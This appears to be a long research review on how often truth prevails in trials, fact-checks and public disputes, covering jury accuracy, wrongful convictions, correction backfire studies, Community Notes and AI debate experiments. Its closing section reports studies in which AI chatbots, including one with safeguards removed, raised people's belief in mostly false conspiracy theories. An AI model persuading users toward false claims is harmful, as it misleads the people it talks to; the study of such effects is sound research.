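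The 87 percent figure is probably too high. It assumes that judges and juries make mistakes independently, in which case both would have been wrong in fewer than 2 percent of trials. But a liar who fools most of a jury may fool the judge too. If both were wrong in 10 percent of trials, the same rate of agreement would imply an average error rate of about 22 percent. Spencer also thinks that judges are probably somewhat more accurate than juries. If they were 10 percentage points more accurate and errors were still independent, the estimate for juries would fall to 82 percent.

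He therefore treats 87 percent as an upper limit. The true figure could be higher if judges and juries tended to err in different cases, for example because jurors reacted against a judge who seemed to favour one side. He expects this to be rare.

A verdict can be "correct" in the sense that it follows the law given the evidence, or in the sense that it matches the facts. If a jury acquits a guilty man because the evidence against him was weak, its verdict is correct in the first sense but not the second. Spencer's formula works for either sense, as long as the assumptions about errors hold for that sense.

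### Errors about the innocent and the guilty

The overall accuracy of 87 percent counts wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals together. To separate them, Spencer used judges' and jurors' ratings of the strength of the evidence, which were also in the questionnaires. He fitted a latent class model, under the assumption that every defendant belongs to one of two hidden groups, the guilty and the innocent, and estimated the group sizes and error rates that best explain the pattern of verdicts and ratings.

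In his preferred version, 28 percent of the defendants were innocent. Juries convicted 25 percent of the innocent (with a standard error of 7 percentage points) and acquitted 14 percent of the guilty (standard error 3). Of the people they convicted, 10 percent were innocent (standard error 3).

Juries could convict a quarter of innocent defendants even if only a tenth of the people they convict are innocent, because the first figure is a share of innocent defendants and the second is a share of convicted defendants. Applying the estimates to 100 defendants shows the difference.

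| | Acquitted | Convicted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Innocent | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Guilty | 10 | 62 | 72 |
| Total | 31 | 69 | 100 |

The seven wrongly convicted people make up a quarter of the 28 innocent defendants but only a tenth of the 69 people convicted. On the same figures, about a third of those acquitted were guilty.

In these estimates, juries convicted 86 percent of the guilty and 25 percent of the innocent, a truth advantage of 61 points if we ignore any difference between the lawyers. For judges, the estimates are 98 percent and 37 percent, also a difference of 61 points. So judges may be no better than juries at telling the guilty from the innocent, just more willing to convict. They are slightly more accurate overall because most defendants are guilty.

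*On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals* (Spencer, 2007) estimates that juries acquitted only about 1.4 guilty people for every innocent person they convicted, compared with Blackstone's ratio of ten to one. But this ratio depends on both how cautious jurors are and how many innocent people stand trial. If hardly any of the defendants had been innocent, the same jurors would have come much closer to Blackstone's ratio.

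These estimates are fragile. The estimated share of innocent defendants convicted falls from 25 percent to 17 percent if we leave out five trials in which the jurors convicted despite rating the evidence as weak. The statisticians Joseph Gastwirth and Michael Sinclair applied a different model to 411 of Kalven and Zeisel's burglary and car theft trials, and estimated that juries convicted about 1 percent of innocent defendants, with a standard error of 9 points. The 290 trials were also not a random sample. The researchers chose Los Angeles and Washington partly because of concerns about hung juries there. Spencer calls his estimates "no basis for action other than future studies".

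Models like his also tend to overstate how often verdicts are correct, as *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) explains. The model has no data on which verdicts are correct, so it infers this from agreement between the judge and jury. If they both make the same mistake, the model is likely to count it as a correct verdict.

This happened in a survey of University of Maryland graduates, whose answers could be checked against the university's records. Researchers asked them three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a bad grade. On the first question, 26 percent of those with a D or an F failed to admit it, but a latent class model that used only the answers estimated the figure at 2 percent. Presumably, many of the graduates who hid or forgot a bad grade on one question did the same on the others, which made their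 answers consistent. If a judge and jury believed the same liar, such a model would likewise overestimate how often their verdicts are correct.

### Convictions checked against later evidence

Researchers who check old convictions don't have to rely on agreement, but they can check only certain kinds of case. Gross and colleagues studied 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States between 1973 and 2004. They estimated that at least 4.1 percent of Americans sentenced to death are innocent, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 5.2 percent. Only 117 of the people they studied, or 1.6 percent, had been exonerated by the end of that period. The estimate is higher because many had been sentenced recently or had left death row, and prisoners on death row were about eight times as likely to be exonerated as those who had left it.

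Gross and colleagues consider the estimate conservative because courts may spare prisoners from execution partly over doubts about their guilt. Prisoners who leave death row would then be more likely to be innocent than those who stay. If those who leave were twice as likely as the average prisoner to be innocent, and nobody who was executed was innocent, the estimate would rise to 4.4 percent. But if a fifth of the exonerated prisoners were guilty, it would fall to 3.3 percent.

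These figures apply only to death sentences, which make up less than a tenth of 1 percent of American prison sentences. Police and prosecutors may pursue a murder case on weaker evidence than they would a burglary, which would make false convictions more common in murder cases, but nobody has the data to compare the error rates. Justice Antonin Scalia once cited an error rate of 0.027 percent for all American felony convictions. As Gross and colleagues point out, that figure divides the known exonerations, nearly all of them for murder or rape, by all felony convictions, including those for drug possession and car theft. It is correct only if every wrongful conviction, even for lesser crimes, has been discovered. Cassell, in *Overstating America's Wrongful Conviction Rate?*, argues that the usual estimates for violent crime, 1 to 4 percent or more, are too high.

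A more systematic check was possible in Virginia because some old evidence survived by chance. In the 1970s and 1980s, the forensic scientist Mary Jane Burton and colleagues she had trained attached swabs and scraps of cloth to their paper files, and these samples survived when the state destroyed most of its old evidence. Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Conviction*, used DNA tests of the samples to study murder and sexual assault convictions from 1973 to 1987. The tests covered people whether or not they had claimed to be innocent, which avoids the main bias in lists of exonerations.

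Of 430 convictions involving sexual assault, 231 had usable DNA results, and in 29 of those (12.6 percent) the results supported exonerating the convicted person. After adjusting for differences between cases with and without usable DNA, Walsh and colleagues estimate a rate of 11.6 percent.

The researchers describe this estimate as a possible upper limit, because a man can be guilty even if his DNA is missing from the evidence. In one case, a co-defendant testified that both men had taken part in a rape, and a urologist testified that the man whose DNA was missing might have been impotent at the time. After reading the court files in cases like this, the researchers stopped counting 14 convictions as likely errors. The estimate also covers crimes from before DNA testing, when a victim's mistaken identification was much harder to disprove. A laboratory could now clear many wrongly identified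 suspects before trial.

Newer studies have tried to cover more ordinary crimes. Charles Loeffler and colleagues surveyed nearly 3,000 people entering Pennsylvania's state prisons, and 6 percent reported a wrongful conviction, according to Penn Arts & Sciences' *Wrongful Convictions Reported for 6 Percent of Crimes*. Loeffler also treats this as an upper limit, because he expects more guilty people to claim innocence than innocent people to admit guilt.

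| Source | Convictions covered | Estimated share that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gross and colleagues | US death sentences, 1973–2004 | At least 4.1% |
| Walsh and colleagues | Virginia sexual assaults, 1973–1987 | 11.6%, possibly less |
| Penn Arts & Sciences | People entering Pennsylvania state prisons | 6% or less |
| Spencer | Jury convictions in four US courts, 2000–2001 | About 10%, with large uncertainty |

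These estimates don't necessarily conflict, because they cover very different crimes and detect errors in very different ways. Spencer's is the only one limited to jury verdicts, and it depends more heavily on assumptions than the others.

Exoneration counts are a poor basis for comparing adversarial and inquisitorial courts. Toglia, Helm and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions*, report 4,272 cases in the American registry of exonerations. *European exonerations* reports only 144 as of May 2026 in the European registry, which covers many countries with inquisitorial traditions. But the European registry opened in 2024, twelve years after the American one, and countries differ in how willing they are to reopen old cases. Toglia and colleagues warn against treating such registries as measures of how common wrongful convictions are. They also find that false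 confessions, mistaken witnesses and official misconduct recur under both systems.

### Malpractice claims and independent doctors

An expert whom neither side has hired can also check the outcome of a civil dispute by reviewing the file. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) had doctors review 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers and decide whether a medical error had injured the patient.

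Patients received money in 73 percent of the 889 claims where the reviewers found such an error, and in 28 percent of the 515 where they found an injury but no error. The system therefore paid valid claims at a rate 45 percentage points higher than invalid ones, though it left more valid claims unpaid than it paid invalid ones. For every dollar patients received, another 54 cents went to lawyers, experts, courts and other overheads.

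Only about 15 percent of these claims ended in a trial verdict, so they mainly show how well settlements follow the merits. *Doctors & Juries* (Peters 2007) examined trials specifically, using three decades of research. In a later summary, Peters reported that doctors win 80 to 90 percent of trials when independent reviewers think the evidence of negligence is weak, about 70 percent when they think it is borderline, and 50 percent when they think it is strong. Patients with strong cases are 30 to 40 percentage points more likely to win than those with weak cases, but they still lose half the time.

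Peters suggests several reasons why doctors do so well. They have more money to spend on their defence, which is an advantage unrelated to the facts. Jurors respect them and may dislike people who seem to profit from an injury. Jurors also give doctors the benefit of the doubt when the evidence conflicts, which is roughly what the burden of proof requires.

The reviewers' opinions can also be wrong. Doctors often disagree about whether a colleague was negligent, and they may judge colleagues too kindly. Studdert's reviewers could also see how each claim had ended. The researchers told them to ignore the outcome, but it may have influenced them anyway. If it did, payments matched merit less closely than the study found.

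### Which cases reach a verdict

Courts decide only the disputes that nobody has dropped or settled. George Priest and Benjamin Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, explained why these are unusual. Suppose a patient claims £100,000 and a trial would cost each side £10,000. If she thinks she has a 60 percent chance of winning, she should accept anything over £50,000. If the insurer agrees about her chances, it should pay anything up to £70,000, so they can settle. In general, they go to trial only if

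(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *J* > *c*₁ + *c*₂,

where *p*₁ is the patient's estimate of her chance of winning, *p*₂ is the insurer's estimate of the same chance, *J* is the sum at stake and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two sides' costs. Here, the patient has to be more than 20 percentage points more optimistic than the insurer.

A patient and an insurer are unlikely to go to trial if both have seen an X-ray of a clamp left inside her. Trials therefore tend to involve cases whose outcome is hard to predict. This may partly explain why patients lose half of their strong cases in court. Insurers have probably settled most of the cases that looked strong to everyone, and the remaining strong cases may include patients whose testimony is unconvincing.

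Prosecutors drop many weak criminal cases, and defendants facing overwhelming evidence often plead guilty. The mix of cases that remains has a large effect on how accurate courts appear. In some of Kalven and Zeisel's trials, the judges also said whether the question of guilt was clear or close. Judge and jury agreed in 91 percent of the 675 clear cases and 59 percent of the 516 close ones. Spencer's formula converts these rates to accuracies of about 95 percent and 72 percent. The same courts could therefore appear much more or less accurate depending on which cases prosecutors brought, even if the quality of argument stayed the same.

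For the same reason, we can't rank courts by how often judge and jury agree. They agreed in 88 percent of cases in Los Angeles and 89 percent in Phoenix, but only 66 percent in the Bronx and 64 percent in Washington. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that if Bronx juries had a reputation for acquitting people, lawyers there would take different cases to trial. Judges and juries in the Bronx could then disagree more often because the cases are closer, even if the juries are as accurate as those elsewhere.

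Most convictions involve no trial. About 95 percent of American felony convictions come from plea bargains, as Gross and colleagues note, and in England and Wales around 70 to 80 percent of defendants plead guilty. In *Measuring Innocence*, Zalman and Norris (2021) criticise studies of wrongful conviction for neglecting these pleas or making unsupported assumptions about them. Innocent people sometimes plead guilty, perhaps because they fear a much longer sentence after a trial. One of the men the Virginia DNA tests appear to clear had pleaded guilty to statutory rape.

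Even at trial, the verdict depends heavily on what the police have already done. If they arrest the right person and collect good evidence, most juries will reach the right verdict even after mediocre arguments. If a witness has picked out the wrong man and the police have stopped looking for anyone else, the defence may have no better evidence to offer the jury. Officials may also have concealed evidence that would help the defence, as they did in many cases that later ended in exoneration.

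Spencer estimates that convicting every defendant without a trial would have been right 72 percent of the time, and that juries were right 83 percent of the time. It is hard to tell how much of that improvement came from the lawyers' arguments, because jurors might have achieved some or all of it by reading the police file on their own. Comparing juries with judges doesn't help, because the judges heard the same lawyers. To measure the effect of the arguments, researchers would need a third verdict in each case, from someone who had seen the evidence but heard neither side argue about it.

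## Whether corrections work or backfire

The effect of a correction is easier to test than the effect of lawyers on a trial, because researchers can withhold a correction but can't rerun the same trial without lawyers. They show everyone a claim they know to be false, correct it for a randomly chosen half, and compare what the two groups believe. Fact-checkers hope the corrected group will believe the claim less. If it believes the claim more, researchers call this a backfire effect, and people often cite that risk as a reason not to correct false claims at all.

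### The Iraqi weapons experiment

The best-known evidence for backfire comes from Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010). In autumn 2005, they had 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news article that quoted President George W. Bush defending the Iraq war by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. For some students, the article also described the Duelfer Report, an official American investigation which had found that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction, and no active programme to make them, just before the United States invaded. The students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had such weapons but Saddam hid or destroyed them just before American forces arrived.

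Among the 97 students who were not conservatives, agreement was 22 percent without the correction and 13 percent with it. Among the 33 conservatives, it was 32 percent without the correction and 64 percent with it. Nyhan and Reifler thought that the conservatives argued against the correction in their heads and so ended up with more reasons for their original belief than they started with. They doubted that distrust of the media explained the result, because people who distrust a correction should ignore it rather than agree more with the claim it corrects.

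With about 16 conservatives in each group, the difference amounts to about five people. The wording of the question may also have contributed. A conservative who had just read that Iraq had no stockpiles may have wanted to reconcile this with Bush's warnings, and could do so by agreeing with the statement that Saddam had hidden them.

Nyhan and Reifler tried again in spring 2006, with 197 students, a simpler news article and a simpler question. This time, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had had the weapons. By then, the Bush administration had moved away from weapons as its reason for the war, and conservatives may have cared less about the subject. They also told some students that the article came from the *New York Times* and others that it came from Fox News, but found no sign that the source mattered. The most famous backfire in their paper had disappeared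 within months, though the paper reports others.

### Fifty-two more claims

Wood and Porter (2016) looked for backfire on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*. The final version, published in 2019, describes five experiments in which more than 10,100 people read misleading statements by American politicians on 52 issues, with or without a correction. They included the sort of polarised issues on which backfire seemed most likely, but found no backfire. An early draft, which Poynter (2016) reported on, covered 36 issues and found backfire on only one, the Iraqi weapons.

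People responded more readily to some corrections than to others depending on their politics, but the differences were small. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections had a statistically significant effect on 85 percent of issues among liberals, 96 percent among moderates and 83 percent among conservatives.

### Repeating the claim

Nyhan and Reifler's theory applies to people whose political beliefs are under threat, and psychologists call this kind of backfire a worldview effect. Another kind, the familiarity effect, could happen to someone with no stake in the matter. For example, it is hard to correct the claim that a vaccine alters people's DNA without repeating it, and a reader might later remember the claim but forget the denial. People also tend to believe statements they have met before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

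The main evidence for familiarity backfire was an unpublished study of a "myths vs. facts" flyer about flu vaccines. Half an hour after reading the flyer, people misremembered many of the myths as facts and thought less of the vaccine than people who had not read it. Partly because of this study, experts advised journalists and teachers to avoid repeating a myth when correcting it.

*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) tested this advice in conditions that favoured backfire. The study used false claims that hardly anyone had heard, so that the correction would introduce them. Each correction consisted of the claim, the word "FALSE" and a red cross, with no explanation. Participants came back a week later, when they would have forgotten many of the corrections but might still find the claims familiar. They then rated from 0 to 10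 how far they agreed with statements that would make sense if the claims were true.

In the first experiment, with 371 people, those who had seen only the corrections scored 5.40, compared with 5.06 for those who had seen nothing. This backfire effect was small but statistically significant, although the two groups gave nearly identical answers when asked directly about the claims. In the second experiment, with 939 people, the scores were 4.99 and 5.01, so the effect did not recur. A third experiment made it harder for some participants to concentrate on the corrections. Across all three experiments, with 1,718 people, Ecker and colleagues found substantial evidence against familiarity backfire and concluded that it is safe to repeat a false claim to correct it. They also describe a study in which a flyer that set myths beside facts reduced misconceptions more than one that gave only the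 facts.

### Backfire from unreliable answers

Some people will always report a stronger belief after a correction, because survey answers vary from one occasion to the next. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, measured how much of the apparent backfire this could explain. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 Americans, participants rated their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10, then again three weeks later. About half of the participants received corrections after their first ratings. One claim was that Marmite, the British yeast spread, is made mainly from meat. An American who has never thought about Marmite might answer 3 the first time and 5 the second for no particular reason.

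In the first experiment, an average of 13 percent of people who received a correction raised their rating of the claim by at least two points, compared with 24 percent of those who received no correction. Without the control group, the 13 percent would have looked like backfire. In both experiments, no claim's rating rose significantly more often with a correction than without one.

Swire-Thompson and colleagues then measured each claim's reliability, meaning how closely the control group's second ratings matched their first. Claims with less reliable ratings appeared to backfire more after a correction, with correlations between reliability and backfire of −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second. Claims that people considered important or believed strongly did not backfire more, although the worldview theory predicts that they would. An earlier review by some of the same researchers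 also linked backfire to less reliable measures. In 81 percent of the backfire effects it covered, belief had been measured with a single question, which is usually less reliable than several, although only half of all the measures in the review used a single question.

Unreliable answers could explain Nyhan and Reifler's result only indirectly. They compared two randomly assigned groups rather than the same people before and after, so unreliable answers would have affected both groups. But this noise makes chance differences between small groups larger, and researchers who examine several subgroups have more chances to find one in which a correction appears to backfire. As far as Swire-Thompson and colleagues know, worldview backfire has appeared only in subgroups, and not always the same ones. It may still happen to some people on some subjects, but that is a poor reason to leave a false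 claim uncorrected.

### How far corrections move beliefs

Corrections usually move people modestly towards the truth. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2023) tested them on about 17,600 people in the last two months of the 2020 US election campaign, when one might expect people to be especially stubborn. Participants read false claims that were then circulating, some followed by real fact-checks from PolitiFact, and rated each claim from 0 (completely certain it was false) to 100 (completely certain it was true).

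Reading a false claim raised belief in it by 4.3 points on average, and also reading the fact-check lowered belief by 10.5 points. People who saw both believed the claim about 6 points less than people who saw neither. The fact-checks significantly reduced false belief in 20 of 24 tests and never increased it. Republicans and Democrats responded about equally to corrections of claims that favoured Republicans, but Democrats responded more strongly than Republicans when the claim favoured Democrats.

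### The dispute over science

False claims about science seemed to be an exception. In 2023, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín reported that attempts to debunk such claims were "on average, not successful". After they corrected some coding errors, their estimate of the average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.26, based on 245 results from 75 studies.

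Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) argued in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this figure was so low because it combined two different effects. The correction effect is how much less people believe a false claim after a correction than after hearing the claim alone. The persistence effect is how much more corrected people still believe the claim than people who never heard it. Chan and Albarracín counted persistence as negative when they combined the two.

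Suppose people who have never heard the claim that a certain vitamin cures colds rate it at 20 out of 100, while people who have read a false article about it rate it at 60. The table shows three possible results for people who read the article and then a correction.

| Belief after the correction | Correction effect (fall from 60) | Persistence effect (excess over 20) | Average, counting persistence as negative |
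| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 40 | 0 | +20 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 30 | −10 |

A correction gets a positive score only if it undoes more than half of the harm. The correction in the second row undoes half and scores zero. The one in the third row undoes less than half, so its score is negative and it counts as backfiring under Chan and Albarracín's definition, even though it leaves people less misinformed than they would have been without it.

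The psychologist Joseph Simmons made the same objection in a blog post, *Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025). He compared the method to judging a diet by averaging the five pounds someone lost with the five pounds they had hoped to lose but didn't. Chan and Albarracín answered that they had used an established statistical method, not a simple average. But Simmons had calculated the simple average too, and it also came to 0.11. Chan and Albarracín estimated the separate effects at 0.39 standard deviations for correction and −0.34 for persistence, and neither margin of error included zero.

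Chan and Albarracín (2025) defend the combined figure in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. By debunking, they meant eliminating a false belief rather than reducing it. Only 28 percent of the experiments had measured both effects, so combining the two used more of the evidence. They also found signs that researchers tend not to publish studies in which corrections fail or false beliefs hardly persist, and they argue that combining the two kinds of result makes the estimate less biased. They add that they never claimed corrections had no effect. Butler and colleagues had found that 35 percent of the papers they reviewed cited the meta-analysis as if it showed this, but Chan and Albarracín counted only 12 percent of the same papers doing so.

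Chan and Albarracín are probably right that 0.39 is too high, if failed corrections are going unpublished. But the two biases may not be equal and cancel out. The combined figure also depends on how many studies of each kind researchers ran, and it doesn't answer either of the questions a fact-checker is likely to ask. The correction effect is the relevant one for deciding whether to publish a correction. An effect of 0.39 means that a randomly chosen person who has seen the correction will believe the claim less than a randomly chosen person who hasn't about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if corrections did nothing. The persistence effect shows that a correction usually doesn't make up for having let the claim spread.

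The original result also depended on the method used to combine the studies. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced it from the same data, but the effect became statistically significant when they used other methods.

### What remains of the false claim

A claim can keep influencing people's reasoning after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Suppose people in an office hear that a colleague was dismissed for stealing, and later that he had moved abroad instead. They all accept the correction, but when money goes missing from an old account, they still think of him first. Ecker and colleagues describe one theory, that a familiar claim comes to mind automatically, whereas people have to recollect the correction and sometimes can't. The mock jurors described earlier, whose verdicts reflected evidence the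 judge had told them to ignore, may have had a similar difficulty, though that evidence was not necessarily false.

As people forget a correction, its effect fades. In Ecker and colleagues' second experiment, people who had just seen the bare corrections scored 3.65, compared with 5.01 for people who had seen nothing. A week later, the score was back to 4.99. The corrections still helped people who had also seen the claims separately, who scored 4.98 after a week, compared with 5.51 for people who had seen only the claims.

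"TRUE" labels had a much more lasting effect. In the first experiment, people who had seen true claims with this label rated them at 5.90 a week later, compared with 3.74 for people who had not seen them. The "FALSE" labels had left no measurable change in direct ratings of the false claims. This makes sense if familiarity makes people more inclined to believe a claim, whatever its label said. But a false claim labelled "TRUE" would presumably benefit too, so the advantage probably goes to whoever asserts a claim over whoever denies it, whether or not the claim is true.

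Detailed corrections seem to reduce belief in false claims for longer than bare labels do. Swire-Thompson and colleagues used corrections of about 60 words, with an explanation and a reputable source, and belief in the false claims was still clearly lower three weeks later. However, they did not compare long corrections with short ones, and they used different claims from Ecker and colleagues.

Coppock and colleagues originally reported that 66 percent of the effect of their election fact-checks remained after a week and 50 percent after more than two weeks. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* later lowered these figures to 49 percent and 34 percent, and the second is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Only one of the six fact-checks tested over the longer period still had a clear effect. Coppock and colleagues cite two other studies, one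 covering three countries and the other ten, in which about 40 percent of the effect remained after two weeks. They also cite a study on false claims about COVID-19 in which the effect did not last.

Corrections probably fade because people forget them. *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that people update their beliefs very well at first but rarely sustain the change, and that those who forget the correction are more likely to return to the false belief. This should be a bigger problem in an election campaign than in a courtroom, because jurors usually start deliberating soon after the closing speeches, while a voter may read a fact-check a month before voting.

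### Accepting the facts and keeping the candidate

Even a correction that people remember may not change the decision it bears on. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments from the 2016 US presidential campaign. Nyhan and Reifler, who had reported that a correction about Iraqi weapons backfired, ran them with Wood and Porter, who had found no backfire in their own experiments. In his speech to the Republican convention, Donald Trump gave the impression that violent crime was rising sharply. In the first experiment, some participants read a news article about the speech with a fact-check saying that crime had fallen dramatically over the long term. The second experiment, run on the night of a presidential debate, corrected the impression Trump had given that Michigan and Ohio were losing jobs.

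The fact-checks made beliefs about crime and unemployment more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on what people thought of Trump. Coppock and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2020. Their fact-checks changed feelings towards the people and groups in the false claims by only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, while beliefs about the facts moved about 13 times as far. The 0.8-point figure comes from the errata. The original article had reported less than a quarter of a point because of a programming error.

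A voter can reasonably accept a correction and still support the same candidate. Someone who supports a candidate because of his views on taxes or abortion has little reason to switch on learning that he was wrong about crime, and may have expected him to exaggerate anyway. But a juror who learns that the only witness to a robbery was somewhere else at the time may have no other reason to convict. So the gap between beliefs and attitudes probably matters more in politics than in a trial that depends on a single fact.

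### Who speaks last

In most of these experiments, people read a false claim, then a correction, and then answered questions. Nobody defended the claim after it was corrected. The first of the 2016 experiments was a partial exception. After the fact-check, some participants read a denial from Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, who questioned the FBI's crime statistics. Others also read his suggestion that the FBI was untrustworthy because it had not recommended charging Hillary Clinton over her emails. The fact-check still made beliefs more accurate. But one short denial is much weaker than a months-long campaign. Experiments with contested corrections or long dialogues with AI systems are a more demanding test.

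The researchers also made sure that participants saw the corrections. Outside an experiment, many people who see a false claim never see it corrected. In Coppock and colleagues' study, the more popular PolitiFact fact-checks were those of claims that favoured Republicans, and they averaged about 139,000 views each over eight weeks, a tiny number compared with the American electorate.

These experiments also don't measure the truth advantage, because the corrections were nearly always accurate. A confident fact-check that called a true claim false might have changed people's minds just as much. To find out, researchers would have to give some participants false corrections of true claims and others equally well-written, accurate corrections of false claims, then compare how much each changed beliefs.

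## Public disputes in which both sides keep arguing

Most of the corrections in the last section went unanswered. In a public dispute about vaccines or climate change, whoever made the false claim usually keeps defending it, and no judge ends the argument. Researchers have mostly studied parts of these disputes, such as a single reply or a pair of opposing experts. Recently, they have also had AI systems argue for both true and false claims. This is a more direct test of whether truth has an advantage than experiments with accurate fact-checks.

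### Replying to a science denier

Scientists sometimes refuse to debate people who deny well-established findings, partly because they fear making things worse. The psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch (2019) tested this fear in six online experiments with 1,773 people. Participants heard or read an interview with a denier. In five experiments he argued against vaccination, saying, for example, that nobody should have to accept a vaccine that isn't 100 percent safe. The other experiment was about climate change.

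Some participants then heard an advocate for science reply with facts, such as the vaccine's safety record. Others heard the advocate expose the denier's technique, which in this case was to demand a certainty that no medical product can offer. A third group heard both kinds of reply, and a fourth heard neither.

Schmid and Betsch found that replying to a science denier with facts reduced the damage to people's intentions to get vaccinated or act on climate change by 0.33 standard deviations, and exposing the denier's technique reduced it by 0.31. Using both was not measurably better than using one. The denier did the most harm when nobody replied. They found no backfire, even among American conservatives, who were more affected by the denier than liberals were and benefited more from a reply.

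But the advocate usually only limited the damage. In five of the six experiments, the discussion tended to leave people less favourable to the scientific position than before, even when an advocate took part. Schmid and Betsch therefore think refusing to appear is better only if it gets the discussion cancelled. The advocate also spoke last and was always right, as were nearly all the fact-checks in the previous section, so these experiments don't measure truth advantage either.

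### One expert from each side

Journalists create false balance when they give two sides similar space although the evidence overwhelmingly supports one. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested whether telling the audience how many experts hold each view is enough to remedy this. In one experiment, 393 Americans each read a statement about economics and saw what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed with it. For example, 93 percent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2 percent disagreed. Some participants also read a short comment from one economist on each side.

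On issues where the economists nearly all agreed, people who read the comments thought there was less agreement and were less likely to think there was enough to guide government policy. The comments had little effect when the economists really were divided. Participants saw the exact percentages on the same screen, so they didn't have to guess how typical the two economists were. The effect was fairly small in similar experiments with film reviews, but Koehler suggests it could be stronger in the news, where a vivid comment may get more attention than a statistic.

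Telling people about a consensus can still help. Northwestern University's *the dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes research in which a statement emphasising the consensus on climate change reduced the weight readers gave to deniers. This is consistent with Koehler's result, because the statement could reduce the harm from false balance without removing it. Jurors make a similar mistake if they assume that two disagreeing experts represent a divided field, and they usually aren't given percentages that could correct it.

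Corrections can also contradict each other. In *Beyond Detection* (2025), Han, Ma and colleagues built an automated fact-checker in which teams of AI agents argue about a claim. It correctly classified 78 percent of 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. Its explanations were about as persuasive as those of professional fact-checkers when it was right, but when it was wrong they could reinforce people's false beliefs, even alongside an accurate explanation written by a human. Someone defending a false claim might therefore benefit from publishing their own "fact-check".

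### Letting opponents choose the correction

Community Notes, on the social network X, uses a designed rule to decide which corrections people see. Users propose notes to add to misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. In a simple vote, the side with more raters would usually win. X instead looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. In its basic form, the algorithm models each rating *r* as

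*r* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here, *μ* is the average rating and *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is. The algorithm infers the viewpoints of the rater and the note, *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ, from patterns in past ratings, and their product is large when the two match. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for shared viewpoints. X shows the note publicly only if *i*ₙ is high enough.

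Suppose 80 raters from one political camp and 20 from the other judge two notes. The first note appeals to 95 percent of the larger camp and 15 percent of the smaller, while the second appeals to 70 percent of each. In a simple vote, the first wins 79 percent to 70. If both camps count equally, as they roughly do under the algorithm, the second wins 70 percent to 55.

Notes that both camps accept seem to be accurate, at least on some subjects. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5 percent of them entirely accurate. But such agreement is hard to get. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90 percent of proposed notes never appeared publicly. An accurate note may fail because one camp dislikes its conclusion, and a false one could pass if both camps share the same mistake.

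Waiting for agreement also delays notes. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that a note reduced reposts by 46 percent after it appeared, but by only 12 percent over the post's whole life, because much of the sharing had already happened. These figures measure how far posts spread, which may not match how many people believe them.

### AI arguments for and against conspiracy theories

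In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. This was surprising because the average effect of interventions in the field is only 0.16, according to a meta-analysis described in Dolan's *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (2026). *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) mentions a follow-up in which the effect disappeared when researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without giving counterevidence. The chatbot argued only against the conspiracy theories, so although the follow-up might suggest that people were persuaded by the truth, it did not compare true arguments with false ones.

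*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after a chatbot argued for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91 percent of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

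| Chatbot | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against it (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

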